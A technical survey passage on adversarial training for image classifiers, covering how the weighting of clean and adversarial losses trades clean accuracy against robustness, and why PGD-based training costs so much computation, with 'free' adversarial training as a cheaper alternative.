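On CIFAR-10, raising the weight β from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 gained about one point for each point lost, and the step from 4 to 5 gained only a third of a point. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range of β, probably because the task is easier.

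A weak test attack can reverse the ranking of two weights. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger CIFAR-10 network with β = 1 and β = 6. Under 20-step PGD, the β = 6 version was clearly more robust, with 56.6% accuracy against 49.1%. Under L-BFGS, a slow attack from 2013, the β = 1 version scored higher, with 84.4% against 81.6%. L-BFGS rarely fooled either version within the budget, so these scores mostly reflect clean accuracy, which was 88.6% for β = 1 and 84.9% for β = 6.

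Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, give AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs for each setting.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |
| PGD examples alone (w = 100%) | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |

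Raising the TRADES weight from 3 to 6 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by two points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one. Raising it from 6 to 9 added only a third of a point under AutoAttack and lowered clean accuracy by almost two. Training on PGD examples alone gave the highest accuracy under PGD, but TRADES with a weight of 6 or 9 did better under AutoAttack. All these figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint from each run by its PGD accuracy on the test images.

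The tradeoff is worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, raising β from 1 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 62.4% to 56.5% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.2% to 26.9%. The best weight also depends on the data. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) recommends a robustness weight of 8/9 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but a larger one for SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, where the extra weight reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

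Tests that vary w can mislead too. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks with w at 0%, 50% and 100% and tested them with Square, an attack that needs no gradients. Accuracy under attack was 70.3%, 68.1% and 66.8%, so ordinary training (w = 0%) appeared the most robust. Ordinarily trained networks have almost no robustness to stronger attacks, so this version of Square was probably too weak to tell the networks apart. Shared batch normalisation layers can also distort results. In Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiment, they caused most of the apparent harm from clean images.

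### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some kinds of data no classifier can be both accurate and robust. A numerical version of their example shows why. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The strong feature equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is random, with mean 0.3·y and standard deviation 1, so it reveals little about y on its own. The attacker may change every feature by up to 0.6.

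| The classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The strong feature alone | 90% | 90% |
| The average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The average of 100 weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign almost always matches the label. But the attacker can lower every feature of a positive example by 0.6. This moves the average of the weak features from about 0.3 to about −0.3, while the strong feature drops from 1 to 0.4 and keeps its sign.

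No classifier can avoid the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Suppose the attacker shifts only the weak features. An attacked positive example with a correct strong feature then looks identical to a clean negative example with a wrong strong feature, so any classifier that labels one correctly mislabels the other. The strong feature is correct in 90% of attacked positive examples and wrong in 10% of clean negative ones. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most nine times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 9% robust accuracy, whatever its size, training data or value of w.

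In the example by Zhang and colleagues, where the correct label alternates along a line, an attacker can also fool the most accurate classifier every time. Both examples allow perturbations large enough to turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that an input changed this way is not a proper adversarial example. In the numerical version above, an input whose weak features average −0.3 almost certainly belongs to the negative class, even if its strong feature is positive, so a classifier that changes its answer is responding correctly to the evidence.

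Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes in standard data sets and found them large compared with the usual perturbation budgets. If any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest image will classify all those images correctly. It will also be robust to perturbations of size up to ε, because a perturbed image stays closer to its original than to any image of another class. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification is "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods.

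Tsipras and colleagues established that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable, but Yang and colleagues showed that the standard image datasets do not make it unavoidable. However, the nearest-image classifier needs the labels of the test images in advance, so it does not show that training can find a classifier that does as well on new images. Yang and colleagues also allow that some very similar images of different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in the test sets.

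Training results suggest that there is still room to improve both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a method from Ye, Zhou and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 53.96% to 57.80% and AutoAttack accuracy from 25.78% to 27.53%, compared with the method it builds on. *MemLoss* (2025) adds adversarial examples from earlier in training to TRADES. In one test, this raised clean accuracy from 87.41% to 88.84%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 68.99% to 69.14%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also aims to raise both accuracies together.

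Several explanations have been offered for why ordinary adversarial training falls short. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews the idea that image networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that small perturbations can destroy, much like the weak features above. Kurakin and colleagues propose that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. This would help on small data sets such as MNIST, where networks overfit, and hurt on ImageNet, where they struggle to fit the training data. Their results with a deeper network are consistent with this, since adversarial training reduced its clean accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the shallower network.

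### How clean training can help

According to *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025), adversarial training can fail to learn useful features that clean training would learn. In the paper's model, each class has two features, and a network learns one of them first. Of the images in a class, 60% contain both features, 20% only the first and 20% only the second.

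In clean training, learning the second feature always reduces the error, because the network can then classify the last 20% of images. Under attack, learning it may not reduce the error, because the weights for a newly learned feature also respond to unrelated patterns, which an attacker can exploit. Until further adversarial training removes this weakness, the new feature makes images with both features easier to attack.

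With the numbers Zhou and Pei choose, learning the second feature lowers the probability of the correct label under attack from 0.52 to 0.21 on images with both features, but raises it from 0 to 0.20 on images with only the second feature. The first group is three times as large, so the average adversarial error rises by 0.15. Training on adversarial examples alone would therefore tend to keep the network from learning the feature.

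A clean term can change this because the clean error falls by 0.20 when the network learns the second feature. A weighted average of the two errors therefore falls as long as w is below about 58%. If later training makes the second feature as resistant to attack as the first, the adversarial error ends up 0.12 lower than before the network learned the second feature. The 58% depends entirely on the assumed numbers, and Zhou and Pei did not propose it as a setting. Still, the example shows how a clean term could improve robustness as well as clean accuracy.

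Zhou and Pei's method uses clean training differently, taking the predictions of a cleanly trained network as labels for adversarial training. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether such labels help. Zhou and Pei suggest that the labels give correct guidance but can be too hard for the adversarially trained network to learn, so a method also has to make the task easier. They report that their method improves both clean and robust accuracy.

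### When the two gradients disagree

With weight w, each training update steps against the gradient (1 − w)·g_c + w·g_a, where g_c is the gradient of the clean loss and g_a is the gradient of the adversarial loss. In the logistic example, the two gradients point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions, so a small step against either one lowers both losses.

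Now suppose g_c = (1, 0) and g_a = (−0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is −0.6. The table shows how fast each loss falls at the start of an update. Negative numbers mean the loss rises.

| Update | Clean loss falls at | Adversarial loss falls at |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0% | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| w = 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| w = 80% | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| w = 100% | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| Conflict-aware rule, γ = 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

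Equal weights still lower both losses, but each falls at only a fifth of the speed it would if training followed its gradient alone. When the adversarial term's weight, w, exceeds 62.5%, the clean loss rises. If the two gradients were exactly opposite and equally long, they would cancel under equal weights and produce no update.

Xue and colleagues measure the conflict as

μ = |g_c| · |g_a| · (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

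where the bars denote length. They argue that μ grows with the perturbation budget. It can never exceed half the squared length of g_a − g_c, and for small perturbations this difference grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation. The upper limit on μ therefore grows with the square of ε. To check whether μ itself does so, they trained a logistic classifier to tell handwritten ones from twos with w = 50%. As the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost quadratically, and both clean and robust accuracy fell.

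However, μ is positive whenever the gradients are not perfectly aligned, even if a step against either gradient would lower both losses. It also grows as the gradients get longer. A rise in μ is therefore weak evidence that the two losses conflict, and a larger budget makes the classification task harder whether or not they do.

Their conflict-aware method replaces the fixed weight with a rule based on the cosine between the clean and adversarial gradients at each update. If the cosine is below a threshold γ, such as 0.8, the method adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to raise the update's cosine with the clean gradient to γ. If the cosine is above γ, the method uses the clean gradient alone.

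With γ = 0.8, the update stays within 37 degrees of the clean gradient, which strongly favours clean accuracy. In the table, the rule does not reduce the adversarial loss, and a sharper conflict between the gradients would make that loss rise. In the logistic example, the cosine of 0.86 is above the threshold, so the rule would not use the adversarial gradient.

On CIFAR-10, Xue and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a PGD accuracy of 74.4% for the conflict-aware network, compared with 82.4% and 47.0% for w = 50%. But AutoAttack cut the conflict-aware network's accuracy to 35.2%. The 39-point gap between the two attacks suggests that following the network's gradients doesn't lead PGD to the most damaging perturbations. Quadrupling the perturbation budget to 32/255 also lowered PGD accuracy only to 70.3%, which suggests the same problem, since perturbations of that size should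 defeat almost any network. With γ = 0.9, clean accuracy rose to 90.1% and AutoAttack accuracy fell to 24.7%, the usual trade-off. These results don't show that the conflict-aware rule improves on a fixed weight.

ExGrad, a method by Ye, Zhou and colleagues, chooses how much weight to give each gradient by measuring its effect. It uses the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient and a second adversarial gradient, computed after also shifting the network's weights in a harmful direction. For every mini-batch, it takes a small trial step with each gradient and measures how far the correct label's score exceeds the highest wrong score on the attacked images after the step. It then undoes the trial steps and combines the gradients with coefficients that add up to 1 but may be negative. Each pass through the training data takes 1.7 times as long as with plain PGD training.

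The method soon gave the clean gradient a negative coefficient in almost every mini-batch. To test whether this mattered, Ye, Zhou and colleagues fixed that coefficient at four values and let the method divide the remaining weight, from 90% to 120%, between the two adversarial gradients.

| Coefficient of the clean gradient | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.91% | 83.27% | 81.81% | 81.17% |
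| Accuracy under 20-step PGD | 55.53% | 56.44% | 57.12% | 57.40% |

The trade-off continues beyond w = 100%. A negative coefficient on the clean loss does not usually make training work against that loss, because most updates still had a component along the clean gradient. That component must have come from the adversarial gradients, so in this experiment they mostly pointed the same way as the clean gradient and rarely opposed it outright.

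Allowing the full method larger coefficients raised accuracy under PGD from 56.51% to 59.23% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 51.25% to 49.96%. The method selects its weights by their effect on PGD examples, so it may adapt the network to PGD specifically.

### Weights for individual examples

A fixed w gives every image the same weighting, although some are much easier to attack than others. Holtz and colleagues compare several methods that give vulnerable images more weight. One of these, GAIRAT, gives more weight to images for which the attack needs fewer PGD steps to fool the network. Another, MAIL, sets the weight using the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely wrong one.

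BiLAW learns the weights with a small extra network. It makes a trial update of the classifier, measures the loss on attacked images from a separate validation set of 1,000, and adjusts the extra network so that its weights would have reduced that loss. It then makes the real update with the new weights. The basic version only redistributes weight among adversarial examples. Combined with TRADES, BiLAW multiplies the stability term by each image's weight, so in effect every image has its own β.

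| Method, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with equal weights | 85.9% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| GAIRAT | 84.7% | 56.8% | 43.4% |
| MAIL | 83.2% | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 83.1% | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| BiLAW | 87.4% | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| BiLAW with TRADES | 87.1% | 57.4% | 53.6% |

GAIRAT gained almost five points under PGD but lost almost five under AutoAttack. BiLAW with TRADES has the best AutoAttack figure, but Holtz and colleagues ran that attack on only 1,000 images, so each AutoAttack figure has a margin of error of about three points. BiLAW's 1.5-point lead over plain TRADES is therefore uncertain, though its four-point lead in clean accuracy is more convincing.

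*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* found that a little extra weight on clean examples raised clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, but a lot of extra weight sharply reduced accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack.

### A weight chosen after training

With a fixed weight w, trying another trade-off means training another network. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by making w an input to the network. During training, each image gets a value of w drawn from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. This value weights the image's clean and adversarial losses, and small additional layers in the network also use it to rescale and shift the features. The user can later choose w without retraining.

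On SVHN, changing the weight took one such network from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy. These results were close to those of networks trained separately for each weight, and sometimes better. The network also worked at weights it had not seen in training, such as 0.25 and 0.7. Wang and colleagues tested robustness with FGSM and several iterative attacks but not with AutoAttack.

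The method needed one set of batch normalisation layers for w = 0 and another for all other values. With shared layers, changing w from 1 to 0.1 had almost no effect, leaving robust accuracy at about 62% and clean accuracy below 94%. Wang and colleagues had also trained separate networks with fixed weights and compared their batch normalisation statistics. The statistics at w = 0 differed clearly even from those at w = 0.1, while those for all the larger values overlapped. This resembles the ImageNet results of Kurakin and colleagues, where going from no attacked images to four mattered more than all the later increases.

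### Choosing the weight

The right weight depends on how often attacks will happen and how much damage they can do. If attackers alter a fraction q of the inputs, a network's overall accuracy is:

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

In the AutoAttack results from Ye, Zhou and colleagues, β = 6 gives a higher overall accuracy than β = 3 if q, the share of inputs that are attacked, is above 27%. β = 9 is more accurate overall than β = 6 only if q is above 84%. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training gives a higher overall accuracy than ordinary training if q is above 16%. That threshold falls to 2% if a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as one on a clean input.

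For TRADES, β = 6 is a sensible starting point on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues found that values from 1 to 10 work well. There is no comparable default for w. Goodfellow and colleagues' 50% was a first guess, and Kurakin and colleagues' 23% was a compromise based on one-step attacks. A practitioner could train with all the weight on adversarial examples, then try adding a clean term at a few different weights, with separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images if the network uses them.

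Candidate weights should be compared using AutoAttack on validation images kept separate from the final test set. Near the flat end of the curve, results for neighbouring weights can differ by less than half a point, so each weight needs several training runs. If that takes too much compute, a once-for-all network can first narrow the range so that only two or three weights need separate training.

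## Why does generating adversarial examples at every step cost so much?

Choosing the weight between the two loss terms can take a dozen training runs, and each adversarial training run is slow. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training a network on CIFAR-10 took 13 hours in the ordinary way and 90 hours with a seven-step PGD attack. Nearly all of the extra time goes to the attack, which runs the network forwards and backwards seven times on every mini-batch before each update to the network's weights.

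### Counting the passes

Ordinary training takes one forward-backward pass per mini-batch. Generating adversarial examples with a K-step PGD attack takes K passes, and updating the weights on those examples takes one more, for a total of K + 1. Adding the clean loss on the original images brings the total to K + 2.

The attack may also alter only a fraction ρ of the mini-batch and replace the original images with the attacked ones. The clean images then take 1 − ρ passes and the attacked ones ρ(K + 1), for a total of ρK + 1. Mei and colleagues derive these formulas using one pass over one image as the unit of computation.

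| What the network trains on | Passes per mini-batch | K = 1 | K = 7 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked images | K + 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Clean and attacked versions of every image | K + 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| A batch with half its images attacked (ρ = 0.5) | ρK + 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

Kurakin and colleagues generated adversarial examples from half of each batch, using a single-step attack, so their training took only one and a half times as much computation as ordinary training.

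The adversarial share w does not appear in these formulas. In Goodfellow and colleagues' loss, a share of 10% takes as much computation as a share of 90%, because the program has to compute both the clean and the adversarial loss in full. It can skip the attack only when the share is 0%, and the clean pass only when the share is 100%.

AdvProp uses a five-step attack and trains on both the clean and attacked versions of every image, so it takes seven passes: five for the attack and one for training on each version. Mei and colleagues tested AdvProp with no more computation than ordinary training. Their ordinarily trained ImageNet network reached a clean accuracy of 76.2% after 105 epochs, or runs through the training data. AdvProp reached 77.0% in 105 epochs, but used seven times the computation. With 15 epochs, which take the same computation as ordinary training, it reached 66.8%. A one-step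 version takes three passes and reached 73.9% in 35 epochs. Given the same computation, both versions did worse than ordinary training because the attack used computation that could have gone to training for more epochs.

### Why the steps have to run in order

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually train neural networks, are fast because they do many calculations at once. They can attack all the images in a mini-batch together, but they must run the K steps of the attack in order, because PGD computes each new gradient at the point where the previous step ended. With more GPUs, the program can split the mini-batch into smaller parts or attack from several random starts side by side, but every attack still takes K passes, one after another.

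The updates must also run in sequence, because each attack uses the current weights and so has to wait for the update from the previous mini-batch. With ten attack steps, every update takes at least eleven passes in a row. The clean pass in a mixed loss does not depend on the attack, so a second GPU could run it while the first generates the adversarial examples. The clean term would then add computation but no waiting time.

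If all the adversarial examples were prepared before training, they would target weights that training then changes, although each training step would be faster. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) attacked images using a network's weights from earlier epochs of adversarial training, then tested the finished network on the resulting examples. They concluded that the early examples differ greatly from those the finished network has to resist and are of little use to it.

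### A finer count

The K + 1 formula assumes that every pass takes the same amount of computation, but an attack step can skip part of the work. Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs, and therefore a million weights. The forward run multiplies every weight by an input, which takes a million multiplications. The backward run uses the gradient for the layer's outputs to compute the gradient for its inputs, which the previous layer needs, and the gradient for each weight. Each of these two computations takes another million multiplications. A weight update needs both, but an attack needs only the gradient passed back to the input.

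If a forward run costs 1 and each kind of gradient costs 1, an ordinary training pass costs 3 and an attack step costs 2. The cost of PGD training relative to ordinary training is then

(2K + 3) / 3

With a clean term, adversarial training takes (2K + 6) / 3 times as much compute as ordinary training, where K is the number of attack steps. For AdvProp's five steps, that is 5.3 times as much instead of seven, and the attack's share of the total falls from 71% to 63%.

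Other researchers count the computation in the same way. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), which applies adversarial training to extracting information from biomedical texts, assumes that a backward run takes twice as much computation as a forward run. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) estimates that an attack step on a language model takes about 4ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual estimate for a training pass is 6ND, so the attack step again takes two-thirds as much computation. Mei and colleagues mention this difference but leave it out to keep their formulas simple.

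### Measured training times

Training times from several research groups provide a check on both counts. Shafahi and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues report such times, and so do *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026). The table divides the time for adversarial training by the time for training with one pass per mini-batch.

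| Source and data set | K | Measured ratio | K + 1 | (2K + 3) / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 6.9 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 6.4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8.0 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 10 | 6.2 | 11 | 7.7 |
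| Gupta and colleagues, CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 10 | 6.7 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 10 | 6.0 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 40 | 20.5 | 41 | 27.7 |

Shafahi and colleagues reported that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418. On CIFAR-100, training took 811 minutes without an attack, 2,053 with two steps and 5,157 with seven. The CIFAR-100 times fit the line 811 + 621K to within a minute, where K is the number of steps, so the added time grows in proportion to K. Each step added 77% of the ordinary training time, which is between the 100% predicted by the simple count and the 67% predicted by the finer one.

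The times from Wong and colleagues almost exactly match a simple count of one pass for each attack step plus one for the weight update. An epoch took 13.1 seconds with one pass per mini-batch, 25.4 with a one-step attack and 104.9 with seven steps. One possible reason for the close match is that their program computed the weight gradients at every attack step and discarded them, as some implementations do.

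Gupta and colleagues measured ratios below both counts. Adversarial training took 6.8 hours instead of 1.1 for the ResNet-50, and 14.7 instead of 2.2 for the WideResNet. Some of the work in training, such as loading images and updating weights, happens once per mini-batch however many steps the attack takes. If this work took up a fifth of ordinary training time, the ratio predicted by the finer count would fall from 7.7 to 6.3. It probably matters even more in Johnson and Rim's experiment, which used a small network and mini-batches of only 30 digits. Their time per epoch with K attack steps was about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so each step added about half the ordinary training time.

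The ratio of training times can also exceed K + 1. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues found that two-step PGD training took 3.46 times as long as their "free" method, which makes one pass per update. The ratio may have exceeded three because the free method used every mini-batch four times in a row and so loaded far fewer images.

Each extra step adds about the same amount of time, but the gain in robustness shrinks. On CIFAR-100, two steps gave Shafahi and colleagues 16.5% accuracy under a 100-step attack, up from zero. The next five steps added 52 hours of training and only another 6 points. In *SORA*'s experiments with a wide network on CIFAR-10, going from two steps to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.7% to 47.2%, but took 11 passes instead of three. In Johnson and Rim's experiments on digits, an epoch took 110.5 seconds with 40 steps and, by their formula, about 13 seconds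 with three. Under AutoAttack at the budget used in training, the 40-step network had 96.6% accuracy and the three-step network had 96.2%.

### What the clean term adds

A clean term increases computation only slightly when the attack has many steps. Xie and Yuille's 30-step attack on ImageNet takes 31 passes per update without clean images and 32 with them. With a ten-step attack, the clean term adds 9% by the simple count and 13% by the finer one. With a single-step attack, it adds 50% and 60%, respectively.

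FGSM can avoid most of that extra computation. Its only step starts from the clean image, so the attack already computes the loss on that image for the correct label. A single backward pass can then produce both the input gradient for the attack and the weight gradient for the clean term of the mixed loss. After a second forward and backward pass on the attacked images, the program combines the two weight gradients using α and 1 − α and updates the weights.

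| Training with a one-step attack | Simple count | Finer count |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images alone | 2 | 1.67 |
| Mixed loss, separate clean pass | 3 | 2.67 |
| Mixed loss, clean gradient taken from the attack's pass | 2 | 2 |

If the forward computation, the input gradient and the weight gradient each count as a third of a pass, the clean term still adds a third of a pass, because an attack alone would not need the weight gradient.

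Training can reuse the attack's pass for the clean loss only if both need exactly the same pass. With a random start, the attack runs the network on a noisy image, so the weight gradient is for that image rather than the clean one. An attack aimed at a particular wrong label uses a different loss, so the program needs another backward pass for the correct label. Batch normalisation can also cause a mismatch, because attacks usually run the network in test mode, which normalises with different averages from training. When Mei and colleagues reused gradients across the two modes, training became unstable and the loss stopped being a valid number. In AdvProp, the attack uses the normalisation layers for attacked images, so its pass could not replace the clean one even without a random start.

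The random start is the main obstacle in practice. Wong and colleagues trained on FGSM examples alone, and robust accuracy under a 50-step attack was 0% when FGSM started from the clean image and 44% when it started from a random point. The clean start, which allows a clean term with almost no extra computation, is therefore the version of FGSM least likely to produce a robust network.

TRADES also takes about K + 2 passes, because training has to backpropagate through both the clean and the attacked predictions. It cannot reuse a gradient from the attack for the clean predictions, because the attack starts from a slightly noisy image and does not use the correct label.

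The method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) attacks in one step from a random start, and its loss uses the network's outputs on both the clean and the attacked images. Each update therefore takes three forward passes: one on the noisy image where the attack starts, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image. Pan tried several arrangements with only two passes and considered all of them failures.

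The best of these, however, reached 49.9% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, close to the full method's 50.2% from the same random seed. Three training runs of another arrangement ended with between 5% and 8%. The results show that leaving out the clean run is risky, but not that it always lowers accuracy, because a gap of 0.3 points from a single seed could be chance.

### Memory

The attack multiplies computing time but has little effect on peak memory. During a forward run, the program stores every layer's output for the backward run. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reports that these stored outputs took up most of the peak memory when a vision transformer, a common type of image network, trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The attack steps run one after another, so the program can clear the outputs after each step and reuse the space. Between steps, it needs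 to keep only the original images and their attacked versions.

A mixed loss can take more memory. Running the clean and attacked versions together doubles the number of images processed at once and roughly doubles the number of layer outputs stored. The program can avoid this by running the two groups separately and adding their weight gradients. With batch normalisation, though, each group is then normalised using its own mean and variance, which can change the trained network's accuracy and robustness.

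Training fewer weights also saves memory, but it does not make the attack faster. The same paper compares three methods on the vision transformer using a single GPU.

| Weights that training changes | Peak memory | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6.55 GiB | 1.118 s |
| A selected part | 5.58 GiB | 1.114 s |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 6.13 GiB | 1.629 s |

The savings come from the optimiser, which updates the weights and usually stores one or two extra numbers for each weight it trains. The attack still has to run through the whole network. LoRA's matrices also add calculations to each forward and backward pass, which may be why its updates took 46% longer.

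### What else multiplies the cost

The total time for a project is roughly a product:

training runs × epochs × mini-batches per epoch × passes per mini-batch × time per pass

The attack affects only the number of passes per mini-batch, but this number multiplies the effect of every other factor on training time. A change that adds one hour to ordinary training can add about seven hours with a seven-step attack.

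Each pass takes longer in a larger network, but researchers have a reason to use larger networks for adversarial training because they can be more accurate. Shafahi and colleagues trained networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers on ImageNet with their free method. The larger two took 1.7 and 2.4 times as long as the smallest. Accuracy under a 100-step attack rose from 31.8% to 34.3% and 36.0%, and clean accuracy from 60.2% to 63.3% and 64.4%. If the same proportions held for seven-step PGD, the 152-layer network would take 14 to 19 times as long as ordinary training of the 50-layer one. On CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues' WideResNet took 14.7 hours with a ten-step attack, and their much smaller ResNet-18 took 2.5 hours. The WideResNet's clean accuracy was 13 points higher and its robust accuracy was 11.5 points higher.

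The number of epochs can affect training time even more than the attack does. Wong and colleagues ran Mądry and colleagues' original code on their own machine, and its 205 epochs took 83 hours. They then trained a smaller network with the same number of attack steps to a similar robust accuracy, 45%, in 17.5 minutes. This run took 10 epochs and used a learning rate that rose and then fell once, along with faster, less precise arithmetic. It was 284 times as fast, although each mini-batch still took eight passes. The same techniques also speed up ordinary training, so adversarial training still takes several times as long.

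Long schedules also often lead to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust on new images late in adversarial training even while its loss on the training images keeps falling. Stopping early reduces this overfitting and saves time. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, it cut the WideResNet's training from 14.7 hours to 10.9 and raised robust accuracy from 48.5% to 49.2%. For the ResNet-18, it cut training from 2.5 hours to 1.9 and raised robust accuracy from 37.0% to 40.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 73.8% to 71.0%.

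To decide when to stop, the program has to keep attacking validation images, which takes extra computation. Pan runs a ten-step attack on 1,000 validation images after every epoch. By the finer count, this adds about 2% to the computation for ten-step training on the other 49,000 images, but about 9% to that for one-step training. Pan completes all the epochs and then keeps the version that did best on the validation images, a common practice that protects against robust overfitting but saves no time.

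Hyperparameter searches multiply the training time again, because each setting must be trained separately. Testing five values of one hyperparameter with three runs each takes 15 runs. At the CIFAR-10 speeds that Shafahi and colleagues measured, 15 runs on one machine take 8 days with ordinary training and 56 days with seven-step PGD training.

Settings copied from earlier work can't be relied on to replace a hyperparameter search. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) found that robustness depends on a few hyperparameters in such a complex way that no single setting works well everywhere. *SORA* similarly criticizes many fast training methods for needing extensive tuning for each data set and network, which can use up the time they were meant to save.

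Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, ran one of the larger searches, trying 19,208 configurations across three kinds of network. It took 50,000 GPU hours, or almost six years on a single GPU. They found that the clean and adversarial phases of training need separate settings, which makes the search larger. Choosing the settings separately reduced the error by up to 80% on clean inputs and up to 43% on adversarial ones. To reduce the computation, they propose first testing the settings with a faster form of adversarial training. Its results correlated strongly with those of the slower methods, so a search could use the full attack only for the most promising settings.

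## Can the attack's gradients be reused?

PGD training uses each input gradient for one attack step and each finished perturbation for one weight update, then discards them. Several methods save time by reusing gradients or perturbations, which works as long as the network has not changed too much since they were computed.

### "Free" adversarial training

The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues computes the weight gradient and the input gradient in the same backward pass, with little extra computation. One forward-backward pass therefore updates the weights and moves the perturbation one step.

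A single step makes a weak attack, so the method trains on the same mini-batch m times in a row, starting each time from the previous perturbation. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, 200 epochs become 25.

The logistic example from earlier shows what happens to one mini-batch with m = 4. The weights are (1, −2, 0.5), the input is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the budget is 0.2 and the step size for weight updates is 0.1. When the input arrives, the perturbation is still (0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which was computed for a different input in the previous mini-batch.

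| Pass | Perturbation | Attacked input | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | (0.7, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.598 |
| 2 | (0, 0.2, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.682 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.782 |
| 4 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.776 |

The perturbation carried over from the previous mini-batch has the wrong sign in its first entry, and two steps of size 0.2 correct it. By the third pass the attack is as harmful as the budget allows. The loss then falls slightly because the weights also change after every pass. The next mini-batch starts from the perturbation that the fourth pass produces. A three-step PGD attack followed by a weight update also takes four passes but updates the weights only once.

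The method's drawback is a cruder attack. Each step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, and the step size equals the whole perturbation budget, ε. Since the perturbation starts at zero when training begins, every entry is always −ε, 0 or ε, while PGD with smaller steps can also produce values in between.

On CIFAR-10, the cruder attack was good enough to match seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time.

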